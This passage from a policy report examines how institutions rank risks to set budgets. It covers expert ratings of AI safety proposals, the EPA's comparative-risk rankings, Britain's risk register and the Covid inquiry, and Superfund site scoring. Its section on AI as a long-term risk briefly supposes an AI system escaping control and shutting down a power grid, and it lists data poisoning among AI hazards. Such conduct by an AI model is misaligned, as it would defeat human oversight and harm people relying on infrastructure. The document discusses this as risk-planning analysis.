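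For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had confidently scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these judgments 77% of the time. An alternative method gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Both figures come from pairs chosen because one expert saw a clear difference, so neither supports ranking proposals by gaps of a few tenths of a point.

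A calculation shows why the number of raters matters. If one proposal in each pair really is better and experts make their mistakes independently, agreement of 53% would mean that each expert picks the better proposal about 62% of the time. A majority vote of three such experts would be right about 68% of the time, and a vote of 15 more than 80% of the time. Shared mistakes would reduce the benefit of adding raters.

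Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. In another 21% they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently into an overall preference. Anyone who ranks proposals by a formula such as importance multiplied by tractability settles that second kind of dispute in advance, without asking the experts whether they accept the formula. In 17% of cases, one researcher had simply misread the proposal.

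These results may understate how well experts can sort ordinary grant applications. Baig and colleagues had already discarded many weaker proposals, so the remaining ones were probably harder to tell apart, and some researchers were judging work outside their specialism. Replacing the researchers with AI would not have helped, since the best model tested, Claude Fable 5, matched their preferences on 60% of the final pairs.

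Experts could agree closely and still be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn point out in *TasteVal* (2026) that TASTE compares answers with experts' preferences, not with the results of carrying out the research. The two surveys have the same limitation, since neither checked whether any highly rated project made AI safer.

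## The US Environmental Protection Agency's rankings and its budget

The AI rankings are too recent for anyone to have traced their effect on budgets, but staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began ranking environmental problems in 1986. Over the next decade or so, auditors, state officials and the agency's own analysts wrote about what did and didn't change.

### Thirty-one problems on four lists

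In 1986 the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, asked which of the problems the agency could work on posed the greatest risks. About 75 of its managers and experts spent around nine months on the answer, which the agency published in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Morgenstern, the agency's director of policy analysis, explains how they did it in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

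The staff divided the field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. Most matched an existing programme or law, so that the results would be relevant to real decisions. Four work groups then ranked the problems by four kinds of risk: cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" losses such as poor visibility and damaged materials. They never merged the four lists, because nobody had decided how much each kind of harm should count.

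The groups assessed only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the agency was already spending heavily on it. They also ignored how easy or cheap each risk would be to reduce. According to Morgenstern, this kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, since the results would not amount to recommended priorities.

The groups had to rely on judgment more than they had expected. They had reasonable data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, for example, but hundreds or even thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. The 30 could be a small part of a huge problem, or scientists might have studied them first because they were the worst.

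No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Global warming ranked high for ecosystems and welfare but low for health, while indoor radon ranked high for health but low for ecosystems and welfare. Morgenstern also compares the rankings with the agency's effort and with national opinion polls. In the table, "high" risk means high on at least one list. The polls' category for the last row was chemical waste disposal.

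| Problem | Risk, as staff judged it | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High | Low | Low |
| Worker exposure to chemicals | High | Low | Medium |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

The agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched estimated risk. Morgenstern did not treat every mismatch as a mistake. Water pollution from factories and towns appeared low-risk partly because the agency had worked so hard to control it, and the agency might have to keep doing so. This explanation fits hazardous waste less well, because its risks looked low even without a long history of heavy spending.

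Nobody had studied costs, but Morgenstern strongly suspected that money should move towards the high-risk problems that got little of it. This argument from neglectedness relied on a guess that the first steps against a large risk, such as research and public education, achieve a lot for their cost. Low spending by the EPA also didn't prove that a problem was neglected, since another federal agency could be responsible for it, as one mainly was for consumer products.

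### An outside panel and the risk-based budgeting bills

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked its outside advisers, the Science Advisory Board, to check the rankings. Thirty-nine scientists and other experts produced the board's report, *Reducing Risk* (1990). They called *Unfinished Business* a landmark but seriously doubted its rankings. Its list of 31 problems mixed pollutants, sources of pollution and groups of people exposed to it, and left out the loss of genetic diversity. The health specialists questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available.

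The board therefore sorted ecological problems into three broad groups. It put habitat destruction, extinction, ozone depletion and climate change in the top group, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in the bottom one. For health, it named the four problems for which the data best supported a high ranking: outdoor air pollution, indoor pollution, contaminated drinking water, and chemicals at work. The health list reflects the reliability of the evidence rather than the size of the risks, as Shifrin points out, so a large risk that nobody had studied could not appear on it.

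The board found little correlation between a problem's risk and what the EPA spent on it. It urged small but consistent shifts in spending towards the greatest risks, but said budgets need not be exactly proportional to risk because some risks are cheap to reduce. Its first recommendation was that the agency target the best opportunities to reduce risk, which depend on the available solutions as well as the size of the problem. One subcommittee listed 60 possible measures for 13 problems, and criteria for choosing among them, such as cost and speed. But the board did not recommend any particular measure, so the agency still had no ranked list of measures to fund.

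Some politicians wanted to turn the idea into law as risk-based budgeting. President George H. W. Bush promised in February 1991 to use "risk management budgeting" for threats to health and safety. A House committee then adopted the Ritter–Zimmer amendment, which would have required the EPA to identify at least ten research issues linked to the highest risks, and to plan and budget for them. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's broader bill would have set the agency's priorities by the likelihood, seriousness, magnitude and irreversibility of each risk, none of which concerns the cost of reducing the risk. Both measures were still proposals when Shifrin wrote about them in 1992, and congressional observers thought it unrealistic to extend the idea from research to the agency's regulatory programmes.

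### What happened to the EPA's money

GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. In *Protecting Human Health and the Environment Through Improved Management* (1988), it reported that the EPA had put most of the high-risk, low-effort problems from *Unfinished Business* on its priority list for the 1989 budget year. The ranking had therefore influenced the agency's plans.

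GAO also compared the priority lists for 1987 and 1988 with the budget requests for those years, and found no consistent relationship between listing an issue and requesting more money for it. Five hazardous waste issues were on both years' lists, and four of them were among the key issues for which a budget request included an increase. The same was true of only one of five water issues and none of three air and radiation issues, apart from small increases for research. Hazardous waste was the field in which public concern was high but the staff's estimates of risk were not. These results suggest that getting a problem onto the priority list was a weak way to get it funded. They don't show that the ranking in *Unfinished Business* failed, because the requests came too early for the report to have had much effect on them.

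Wetlands had been on the list since 1985. The EPA's regional offices had 62.6 workyears to protect them, a workyear being one person's labour for a year. A group of EPA staff calculated that the offices would soon need nearly 129. The comptroller's office allowed no increase, and the group moved 2.2 workyears from some regions to others.

The agency could also shift sums under $1 million between many of its programmes during the year, as often as it liked, without formal approval from Congress. GAO looked at five major programme areas in 1987 and found that none gained or lost more than 2% this way. Among the budget items that changed, 10 of the 23 on both priority lists gained money (43%), compared with 17 of the 29 on neither (59%). With so few items, the gap could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that priorities were more likely to gain money than other items.

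Later figures look more encouraging. *Comparative Risk*, a 1997 article by the EPA analyst Gutenson, reports that "higher-risk areas" made up 18% of the agency's proposed budget for 1993 and about 30% for 1994. On a budget of $6 billion, roughly the agency's size in 1991, proposed spending on these areas would have risen from about $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion.

Gutenson does not say that the rankings caused the rise. He uses the figures to ask who sets the agency's priorities, and answers that it had no overriding process for doing so. The rise may have had other causes. The higher-risk areas were 12 broad fields, which included outdoor air pollution and drinking water as well as neglected problems such as radon. Congress had strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could have raised spending on air regardless of the rankings. Bill Clinton also became president between the two proposals.

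The percentages come from the agency's budget requests, not from what Congress approved or the EPA spent, and two years are too few to distinguish a trend from an unusual year. A series starting before 1987, with separate figures for each of the 12 areas, would be much better evidence. But it would still measure only spending, so a larger share for higher-risk areas wouldn't prove that the money prevented more harm.

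By 2000, the EPA formally considered risk in its budget process. In testimony to a Senate committee, the agency reported that recent budget guidance required proposals for new spending to describe the risks they would reduce. Its research office also used relative risk in its annual ranking of research priorities. The testimony does not include figures for how much spending shifted as a result.

### What happened in the states

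The EPA also paid states, Native American tribes and local governments to rank their own problems, at a cost of about $1 million a year in the 1990s. Gutenson counted 39 such projects, finished or under way, by 1997.

Vermont ran one of the pilot projects, which its director describes in *A Focus on Risk* (Minard, 1991). In an informal survey, Vermonters worried most about contaminated drinking water and least about indoor air pollution and radon. A 20-member public committee then studied the evidence for a year. It ranked indoor air pollution and radon among the state's highest risks and drinking water somewhere in the middle. The state's budget was much closer to the survey than to the committee's ranking. Minard judged the project's immediate impact to be "positive but still small" and hoped that small yearly changes would add up.

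Some results are easier to trace:

| Project | What followed |
|---|---|
| Washington State | Several laws, including the state's Clean Air Act of 1991 |
| Hawaii | The state's first indoor air programme, and testing of children for lead |
| Vermont | A new indoor air programme in the health department |
| Ohio | $500,000 for environmental education |
| Elizabeth River, Virginia | Almost $1 million for studies, monitoring and restoration |

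Hawaii is the clearest case of a ranking that led to a programme, because the state had no indoor air programme until the project ranked indoor air pollution as a high risk. Washington's law was probably the most important result. Minard describes it as a response to the project's high ranking of air pollution, but Congress had just strengthened the federal law, so the state might have acted anyway. The EPA testified that some of the measures funded after a project were already under consideration when it began, so they too might have been funded without it.

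None of these places is known to have paid for the new work by cutting a programme that addressed a lower risk. Jones, in *Can Comparative Risk Be Used to Develop Better Environmental Decisions?*, draws on seven years of work with such projects. Leaders in Washington State and Seattle used their political influence to change priorities after the rankings, but even there, Jones reports, resources did not move from a low-risk issue to a high-risk one. Jones also mentions "numerous examples" of shifts in resources, but the cases the article then describes are new activities, such as Ohio's education money.

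The method is partly to blame, because most projects copied *Unfinished Business* in measuring the risk that remained under existing controls. As Morgenstern had warned, such a ranking helps to identify where more effort might be worthwhile, but it doesn't show what people would lose if the agency did less. An official who wanted to cut a low-ranked programme could not tell from the ranking whether the risk would stay low afterwards.

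The projects were also weakest at the stage where they were supposed to consider costs and feasibility. Jones found this analysis less rigorous than the ranking of risks, and reported that participants usually gave up trying to set priorities because they lacked the information. California's experts produced one of the most extensive technical analyses of any project, but nobody had turned it into a ranking when Jones wrote.

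Two projects came closer to the ideal. A university centre ran the Northeast Ohio project, whose participants ranked the risks and then looked for problems on which no government agency was taking the lead. The Elizabeth River project focused on cleaning up one river, which left a narrow range of measures to choose from. Neither project belonged to an environmental agency with programmes of its own to protect. For the same reason, Jones thinks they offer little guidance to an agency that must take money from one programme to pay for another.

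### Why the money was hard to move

The EPA's legal duties were the most obvious obstacle. In 1987 it administered nine major statutes, many with detailed goals and deadlines. Morgenstern writes that the agency could not afford to meet them all, and that Congress did not excuse it for missing one to work on a higher priority. Officials across the agency told GAO that the budget was largely "locked in concrete".

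They may have overestimated how rigid the laws were. An internal review that began in 1983 had found considerable flexibility in them, and White House budget officials agreed. Some congressional staff were willing to consider moving 5% to 10% of funds if the EPA could justify it. GAO concluded that the agency needed to identify where it had room to move money and ask Congress for help where it didn't. The EPA had done little of either, apart from the administrator's remarks to senior managers.

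The agency, however, had to persuade many separate groups within Congress. In *Setting Environmental Priorities*, a 1991 issue of EPA Journal, Reilly counted about 100 committees and subcommittees with some claim to environmental policy. The appropriations subcommittees that handled the EPA's money also dealt with housing and veterans. Members could add line items, sums set aside for a named purpose. Shifrin describes one of about $250,000 for air research that, according to an EPA official, unfairly favoured the north-eastern states. Because line items are added one at a time, nobody has to compare them with other uses of the money.

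Even without Congress, the agency built each budget from the previous one. For 1988 and 1989, EPA programmes could request only their current funding or 5% more. At 5% a year, a programme's funding would take about 14 years to double, but the wetlands staff needed to double theirs almost at once. The agency also estimated each regional office's staffing needs from its past permits and inspections, which favoured programmes that already did this work. One official told GAO that new legislation, rather than the priority list, seemed to decide which programmes got more money.

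Public concern influenced the budget mainly through those laws. As the EPA Science Advisory Board explained, Congress legislated on the problems that worried voters, and the agency's money followed. The example of Vermont's committee suggests that ordinary people may change their minds after studying the evidence for a year. Jones thought this was typical of people who took an active part in the projects, but doubted that just reading the results would have the same effect. If Jones was right, the 39 projects could not have changed many voters' views.

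Finally, the agency had no common scale for harms to health and to nature. The Science Advisory Board ranked ecological and health risks separately, so its lists could not help anyone choose between protecting wetlands and improving indoor air. Morgenstern also asks whether people care more about a low risk of birth defects in future generations or a higher rate of stomach illness today, which better measurements would not answer.

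Vermont's committee did produce a combined ranking, covering health, ecosystems and quality of life. It judged quality of life by seven criteria, including fairness and peace of mind. Minard rejects the claim that such things "can't be combined", arguing that legislatures combine them every time they pass a budget. That is true, but a legislator whose values differ from the committee's has good reason to ignore its ranking.

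### The dispute over "worst things first"

The legal scholar Donald Hornstein criticised risk-based budgeting, which supporters and critics alike summed up as putting the worst things first. As Shifrin summarises the argument, scientists' estimates suffer from uncertainty, faulty methods and industry bias, so experts should not assume the public is simply mistaken when the two disagree. People may have good reason to fear a risk more than its expected loss suggests, because the harm could be catastrophic, uncontrollable or unfairly distributed. Hornstein also thought the public would see it as undemocratic for the government to put its own analysis above their interests.

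To illustrate the fairness objection, suppose two pollutants each cause 100 cancers a year, one across the whole country and the other in a single town of 10,000 people. A ranking by total cases would treat them as equal, although the second gives cancer to 1% of the town every year. Many people who understand these numbers would still want to help the town first.

Shifrin shares Hammitt's objection that a ranking of risks leaves out the costs of solutions, and adds that it ignores who should pay for them. A ranking is especially incomplete as a guide to research, because research is meant to reduce uncertainty, and its value depends on how much scientists could learn as well as on how large the risk appears. Shifrin also worries that if government scientists drew up the ranking, the White House could present its budget as science, making it harder for Congress to dispute. Shifrin proposes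 giving more influence to the EPA's scientists and the science subcommittees in Congress, and less to the White House budget office and the appropriations committees.

Supporters replied that governments set priorities anyway. Minard writes that decision-makers do so every day, often with little information and without choosing their criteria carefully. Gutenson claims only that comparing risks leads to "not perfect decisions, but better decisions". The supporters' reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments should not rank problems at all, but a weaker one to Shifrin, because someone who accepts the need for priorities could still prefer to rank solutions.

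Morgenstern's guess about cheap first steps is the best reply to that objection. If large, neglected risks usually have cheap remedies, a ranking of risks will point to good investments even though it contains no costs. Radon shows why this can't be assumed. It ranked as a high risk and received little effort, but Minard thought education might be the only useful remedy, and the public was indifferent. Leaflets are a good investment only if people act on them, however cheap they are.

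In its Senate testimony, the EPA said that comparative risk assessment, the ranking of unlike problems by risk, "most likely never will be used" as a mechanical way to order its budgets. Its reasons included legal deadlines, community concerns and the difficulty of comparing risks to people with risks to ecosystems. It also said that it sometimes acts on a smaller risk because the remedy is cheaper and more effective, as a funder who compared marginal values would.

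The rankings had more influence where Congress required the agency to use them. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to consider health effects and emissions when scheduling standards for 174 categories of polluters, so the agency built a system that roughly compared their risks. Another part of the act required a list of at least 30 pollutants that most threatened health in cities, and the EPA ranked the candidates and chose 33. A 1996 law required it to focus on the drinking water contaminants that posed the greatest risk. In all three cases the agency compared similar hazards within one programme. The rankings helped it decide which pollutants to tackle first, but not how to divide its budget between air, water and waste.

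## Britain's national risk register and the pandemic it ranked highly

The British government ranks civil emergencies, prepares for them and sets the budget, whereas in the United States the EPA ranked environmental risks and Congress controlled the money. From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British risk assessments described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency. The first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), nevertheless found that the country had been ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency.

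### How officials score an emergency

The National Risk Register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's full, classified ranking. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the Register covers 87 separate risks, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks, and eight linked scenarios.

Each risk has a lead government department, which handles that subject day to day. The health department leads on pandemics, for example. The lead department's staff write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate how likely the event is and how much harm it would do. Panels of experts with independent chairs review the results, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from the Cabinet Office, which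 coordinates the system.

Officials score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then plot it on a matrix. The middle three likelihood bands are 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25%. Each spans a factor of five, much like the logarithmic steps that Levine recommended. For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, such as harm to human welfare or the economy, and base the score on the most severe consequences.

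Officials estimate the chance that an accident or natural disaster will happen within five years, but the chance that a deliberate attack will happen within two, because malicious threats change faster. If an accident and an attack each had a 2% chance of happening in any given year, the accident would score 4 for likelihood, based on a chance of about 10% over five years, and the attack would score only 3, based on a chance of about 4% over two.

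The top score for impact is also very broad. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports that the 2023 register associated catastrophes with more than 1,000 deaths and tens of billions of pounds in damage. The 2026 register places a pandemic and a failure of the water supply in the same square, as catastrophes with a 5–25% chance. As with the Delphi panel's top level, a funder can't tell from the score which would be worse.

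### A 3% chance and 750,000 deaths

Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, and his officials told him that pandemic flu was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. They estimated that 750,000 people would die in a reasonable worst case.

Multiplying the 3% annual chance by the 750,000 deaths gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. That is too high, because 3% was the chance of any pandemic and 750,000 was the toll of an exceptionally bad one. If one pandemic in five were that deadly, the worst case would have a 0.6% chance each year and account for 4,500 expected deaths.

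Even with a correct figure, the Treasury would not have known what to spend. If a testing network costing £100 million a year cut those deaths by a tenth, it would save an average of 450 lives a year, at about £220,000 each. Officials had no estimate of this kind because they wrote the flu scenario without countermeasures, explaining that their effect would depend on the virus.

Hallett found that planners had therefore treated mass illness and death as inevitable, and had not worked out what it would take to prevent them. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the assessment fairly well to plan disaster response and clean-up, but only sometimes to decide on prevention. He repeated the point to the Cabinet Office twice in 2014.

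Planners also overlooked the harm that a response could do. The government had never assessed the risks of a lockdown, which contributed to a 25% fall in Britain's GDP between February and April 2020.

### A coronavirus between two scenarios

Before 2020, the assessments had only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people. Hallett compares the deaths that officials assumed in each:

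| Assessment | Flu pandemic | Other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, matched neither of the register's two scenarios, a flu pandemic and a smaller outbreak of a new disease. Officials had based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003 without causing a pandemic. Their scientific advisers had said that a new disease was likely to emerge, but that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact any further. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which implied that nobody needed to plan for a pandemic of anything but flu.

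The two columns were not comparable. For the 2019 flu figure, officials assumed no countermeasures, but for the other diseases they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. This difference partly explains why flu looked 4,100 times as deadly.

Several departments and witnesses told the inquiry that Covid-19 had been too unlikely for anyone to foresee. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS, which are also coronavirus diseases, had already shown that such a pandemic was possible. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessment, offered a better defence, arguing that no government can plan for everything, so it should build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. She also said that her unit lacked the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios.

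Hammond's approach can work only if the general capabilities include those needed for a new disease. Britain had not prepared to test, trace and isolate people on the scale needed for Covid-19. The assessments had repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS, but the government did not produce one when the inquiry asked for it, and Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

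### Plans without enough money or authority

The high ranking led to contingency plans, exercises and two boards devoted to pandemic flu. But Hallett criticises the system for focusing on groups, sub-groups and documents instead of skills, technology and infrastructure.

Much of the practical work remained unfinished. In October 2016, ministers and officials rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which led to 22 recommendations. The government had completed only eight of them by June 2020. Officials had paused much of their pandemic work to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Hancock told the inquiry that the Brexit work had helped in one respect, by teaching officials how to keep medicines flowing into the country. The choice of the wrong scenario can't explain why the Cygnus recommendations went unfinished, because they concerned flu, which officials had ranked first.

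In its 2018–19 risk register, Northern Ireland's health department warned that inadequate planning might leave health and social care unable to cope with an emergency. Hallett found that the department did too little in response, and the inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do more.

The health department officially owned the risk of a pandemic, but it could not order the Home Office to build health facilities at the border or settle with the Treasury how much support businesses would get. A committee of ministers had once overseen emergency planning, but the government had abolished it. Hallett concluded that no single department can own a risk that affects the whole of government.

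Politicians disputed whether spending cuts had worsened the pandemic's impact. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, denied that austerity had left health and social care less able to cope. He argued that repairing the public finances had allowed the government to borrow heavily when the pandemic came. David Cameron, prime minister in the same years, also defended the cuts. But two expert witnesses on health inequality, Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, told the inquiry that Britain had entered the pandemic with its public services "depleted". In July 2025, Pat McFadden, a minister in the Labour government, criticised his political opponents in the foreword to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, blaming "years of underinvestment in public services" for worsening the impact.

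Even if Osborne was right about borrowing, he could still be wrong about preparedness. A government with sound finances can borrow within weeks to pay people who cannot work, but it can't train nurses or build a laboratory network that fast. Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity in normal times.

Fixing either the scenario or the funding would have left the other problem unsolved. With a coronavirus scenario but no extra money, officials might have known they needed mass testing but been unable to set it up. With more money but only the flu scenario, they could have bought protective equipment and hospital capacity, which help against both diseases, but still had no system for tracing millions of contacts.

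### What the government changed

The UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with Hallett's recommendations. It had already set up a ministerial committee on resilience that includes the health secretary. But it refused to abolish lead departments for the largest emergencies, arguing that the body that knows most about a risk should be responsible for it. Instead, it gave the Cabinet Office a larger role in checking and coordinating preparations. This may help a lead department win cooperation from others, but it does not increase that department's budget.

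Officials have also broadened the scenarios. They now plan for diseases that spread by any of five routes, and the 2026 register describes a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. The government still uses the reasonable worst case as its benchmark for building general capabilities, but departments must also consider other scenarios. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how to use multiple scenarios and will start applying the lessons in 2027.

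In 2021, the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government to set priorities mainly by impact and preparedness, because likelihood is often hard to estimate. Hallett agreed that likelihood should count for less, and the government promised to pilot an assessment based on preparedness by 2026. Knowing where preparations are weak would help officials find useful things to fund. But ignoring likelihood would be a mistake, because a measure that works equally well against two equally bad disasters is worth 100 times as much against one with a 10% chance as against one with a 0.1% chance.

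The first aim of the Cabinet Office's resilience plan is now to assess how resilient the country is, in order to "target interventions and resources". Officials have compared 23 emergency capabilities with the demands of the worst-case scenarios, and a separate team has challenged their findings. The gaps they found could become a list of things to fund. However, the steps reported under this aim are assessments, guidance and expert panels. They do not include the promised pilot, and none of them requires the Treasury or a department to change a budget when a risk scores highly or preparations prove weak.

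Funding for pandemics has still increased. The autumn 2024 budget included £460 million for pandemic preparedness and health protection. In July 2026, Defence Online (2026) reported about £1 billion in health protection measures to support a new pandemic strategy, and £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. These sums may overlap. The experience of Covid-19 is a more plausible main reason for the increase than a high ranking, because pandemic flu had ranked just as highly for about 15 years beforehand.

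Hallett treats the enormous cost of Covid-19 as proof that preparedness is worth paying for, but that cost is only an upper limit on what preparedness could have saved.

### AI as a long-term risk

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, national security or people's way of life. The register's matrix covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government's analysis of 26 chronic risks has no scores for likelihood or impact, because officials thought such estimates work less well for lasting problems that affect whole systems.

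The analysis has a single entry for AI, which lists many hazards without ranking them. They include biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses, more sophisticated cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a model.

AI can affect the register's scores only through other risks. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, make their acute risks worse, and the UK Government's guide gives the example of AI automating cyberattacks. The 2026 matrix puts the general entry for cyberattacks at moderate impact, with a 5–25% chance over two years. If AI raised that chance from 8% to 20%, the score would not change. A funder therefore can't tell from the score how much of the danger comes from AI.

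Loss of control has no obvious place in this system. In February 2026, in response to a parliamentary question about whether the next register would include it, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would, and replied that the existing register referred to AI as a chronic risk. The new entries described in July's guide include a cyberattack on water infrastructure and a large digital failure, but not loss of control. The AI entry in the chronic risks analysis also omits it from the example vulnerabilities, possible futures and map of connected risks.

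Covid-19 fell into a similar gap. An AI system that escaped control and shut down a power grid would cause a sudden emergency, but the government classifies AI under gradual change. Officials could reply, as Hammond did, that they prepare for consequences whatever the cause, and that a plan for a blackout would still apply. That is reasonable for restoring electricity and looking after people without it, but stopping the AI system might take skills and powers that no blackout plan includes.

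The Government Office for Science has taken a broader approach, publishing five scenarios for AI in 2030. In one of them, rapid progress brings "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). Policymakers can test their plans against several futures, much as Hallett recommended for pandemics, but the scenarios do not rank hazards.

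Responsibility for AI risks is divided among government departments. Jarvis said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, covering national security, defence, the economy and society. Under the lead-department system, however, an emergency that AI might cause is the responsibility of whichever department handles that type of emergency. Even if the science department ranked an AI-assisted attack on hospitals as its top risk, it would still depend on the health department to protect the hospitals.

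The AI entry in the chronic risks analysis includes no budget. It lists the UK AI Security Institute, which also awards research grants, and a new Laboratory for AI Security Research as examples of mitigation, but does not give their costs or compare their benefits. The government set up the institute in 2023 and announced the laboratory in 2024, both before it published the analysis.

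## Superfund: a risk score written into a funding rule

American law ties funding for toxic waste cleanup to a risk score more directly than Britain ties spending to its risk register, where a high place does not oblige anyone to spend money. Under a 1980 law known as Superfund, the EPA scores contaminated sites from 0 to 100, and a site that scores 28.50 or more qualifies for the National Priorities List. The law's cleanup fund can pay for a long-term cleanup only at a site on that list.

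The score helps divide money within one programme. It does not affect how much Congress gives that programme, even though EPA staff ranked hazardous waste sites as a medium or low risk in 1987.

### How the EPA scores a site

The agency's Hazard Ranking System covers four pathways by which a site can do harm: groundwater, surface water, air, and soil. According to EPA's *Hazard Ranking System (HRS)*, officials assess each pathway for the likelihood that substances escape, the nature and amount of the waste, and the "targets", meaning the people and sensitive habitats exposed. They multiply the three values and scale the result so that each pathway scores at most 100.

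Suppose lead from an old smelter has reached private wells that supply 22 people, at levels above the health benchmark. Nobody has measured how much waste the site holds. The scoring rules that the agency adopted in EPA's *Hazard Ranking System* (1990) give these values for groundwater:

| Category | Reason | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of release | Lead is already in the water | 550 |
| Waste | Toxicity of 10,000 × minimum quantity of 100, converted by a table | 32 |
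| Targets | 50 for the nearest well, plus 10 for each person | 270 |

The product is 4,752,000, and dividing it by a fixed 82,500 gives a groundwater score of 57.6. If the other three pathways score zero, the site's overall score is

√((57.6² + 0² + 0² + 0²) ÷ 4) = 28.8,

which is just enough for the list. A plain average would give only 14.4. The EPA squares the pathway scores because some extremely dangerous sites threaten people in only one way, such as buried drums that leak into wells but release nothing into the air. A site that scored 40 on two pathways would narrowly miss the list, with 28.3, although its pathway scores add up to more.

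If the wells supplied 21 people instead of 22, the smelter would score 27.7 and fail to qualify. Any cutoff, including the capability thresholds at which AI companies have promised to apply stated safeguards, can turn a tiny difference into a large one. The groundwater score reaches its maximum at 42 people, so the site would score 50 whether the wells supplied 42 people or 42,000. Like the top level of the Delphi panel's scale, the maximum hides differences that matter for spending.

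### Where the cutoff came from

Congress wanted at least 400 sites on the first list, if practicable. EPA's *Hazard Ranking System (HRS) for Uncontrolled Hazardous Substance Releases* (1988) confirms that the agency chose a cutoff score of 28.50 because it produced a list of the required length, not because risks became unacceptable at that point. If Congress had asked for 800 sites, the cutoff would have been lower. The first list had 418 sites according to the 1988 notice, but a 1986 EPA notice gives 406 for the final list of September 1983.

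The EPA revised every part of the scoring system in 1990, so it had to reconsider the cutoff. Some commenters on the draft wanted to lower it, and others wanted to raise it by at least 20 points. One proposed ranking every site that posed any risk and working through them as money allowed. The agency scored 110 test sites, found that few fell between 25 and 30, and kept the cutoff at 28.5 as a "management tool".

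Each state can nominate one site for the list as its top priority, whatever the site's score, and a federal health advisory can also lead to a listing. A high score does not guarantee a place. According to GAO's *Trends in Federal Funding and Cleanup* (2015), the EPA also considers whether another state or federal programme could clean up the site, and seeks the agreement of the state's governor or environmental agency.

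### Permission to spend, then a second ranking

Listing a site allows the fund to pay for a long-term cleanup but does not set money aside for it. Engineers first have to investigate the contamination, compare remedies and design the chosen one. The EPA does not use the original scores to decide which cleanups to fund, because the early investigations behind those scores are too limited to establish how far the contamination extends or what to do about it. Following the scores strictly would also mean stopping work at one site whenever a higher-scoring site appeared.

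A separate panel of agency experts therefore ranks the new construction projects that are ready for funding. The panel has done this since 1995 by rating each project from 1 to 5 on five criteria and multiplying the ratings by fixed weights, according to EPA's *Superfund National Risk-Based Priority Panel*. The table applies the weights to two hypothetical projects.

| Criterion | Weight | Project P | Project Q |
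|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Stability of the contamination | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Concentration, toxicity and volume | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Threat to a significant environment | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Programme management | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Weighted total | | 61 | 68 |

Project Q ranks first, although P poses the greater risk to people. Q's advantage comes from programme management, which includes factors such as economic redevelopment and whether a project is high-profile. These may be good reasons to start a project, but they do not measure risk.

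The panel is closer than the original score to what a funder needs, because it ranks projects that have a design and a price. But it treats cost only as one item under programme management and does not divide a project's benefits by its cost. Suppose the agency has $100 million, one $100 million project has 80 points, and five $20 million projects have 70 points each. If the agency worked down the list, it would fund only the $100 million project, even though the other five together would probably prevent more harm.

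The panel's ranking also affects only part of the construction budget. EPA's *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025* counts 69 construction projects that began that year and 546 that continued from earlier years. Government led only 27 of the new projects under Superfund, while the companies responsible for the pollution or other federal agencies led the rest.

Settlements with polluters are another source of money that is not allocated by risk. According to EPA's *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026), the agency holds about $3.7 billion from such settlements, which it can generally spend only at the sites they name. More than half of the listed sites have no settlement money available. A moderately dangerous site with a solvent polluter may therefore be cleaned up before a more dangerous site whose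 owner has gone bankrupt. Collecting this money is still worthwhile because it saves the general fund for sites where nobody else can pay.

### How the queue grew

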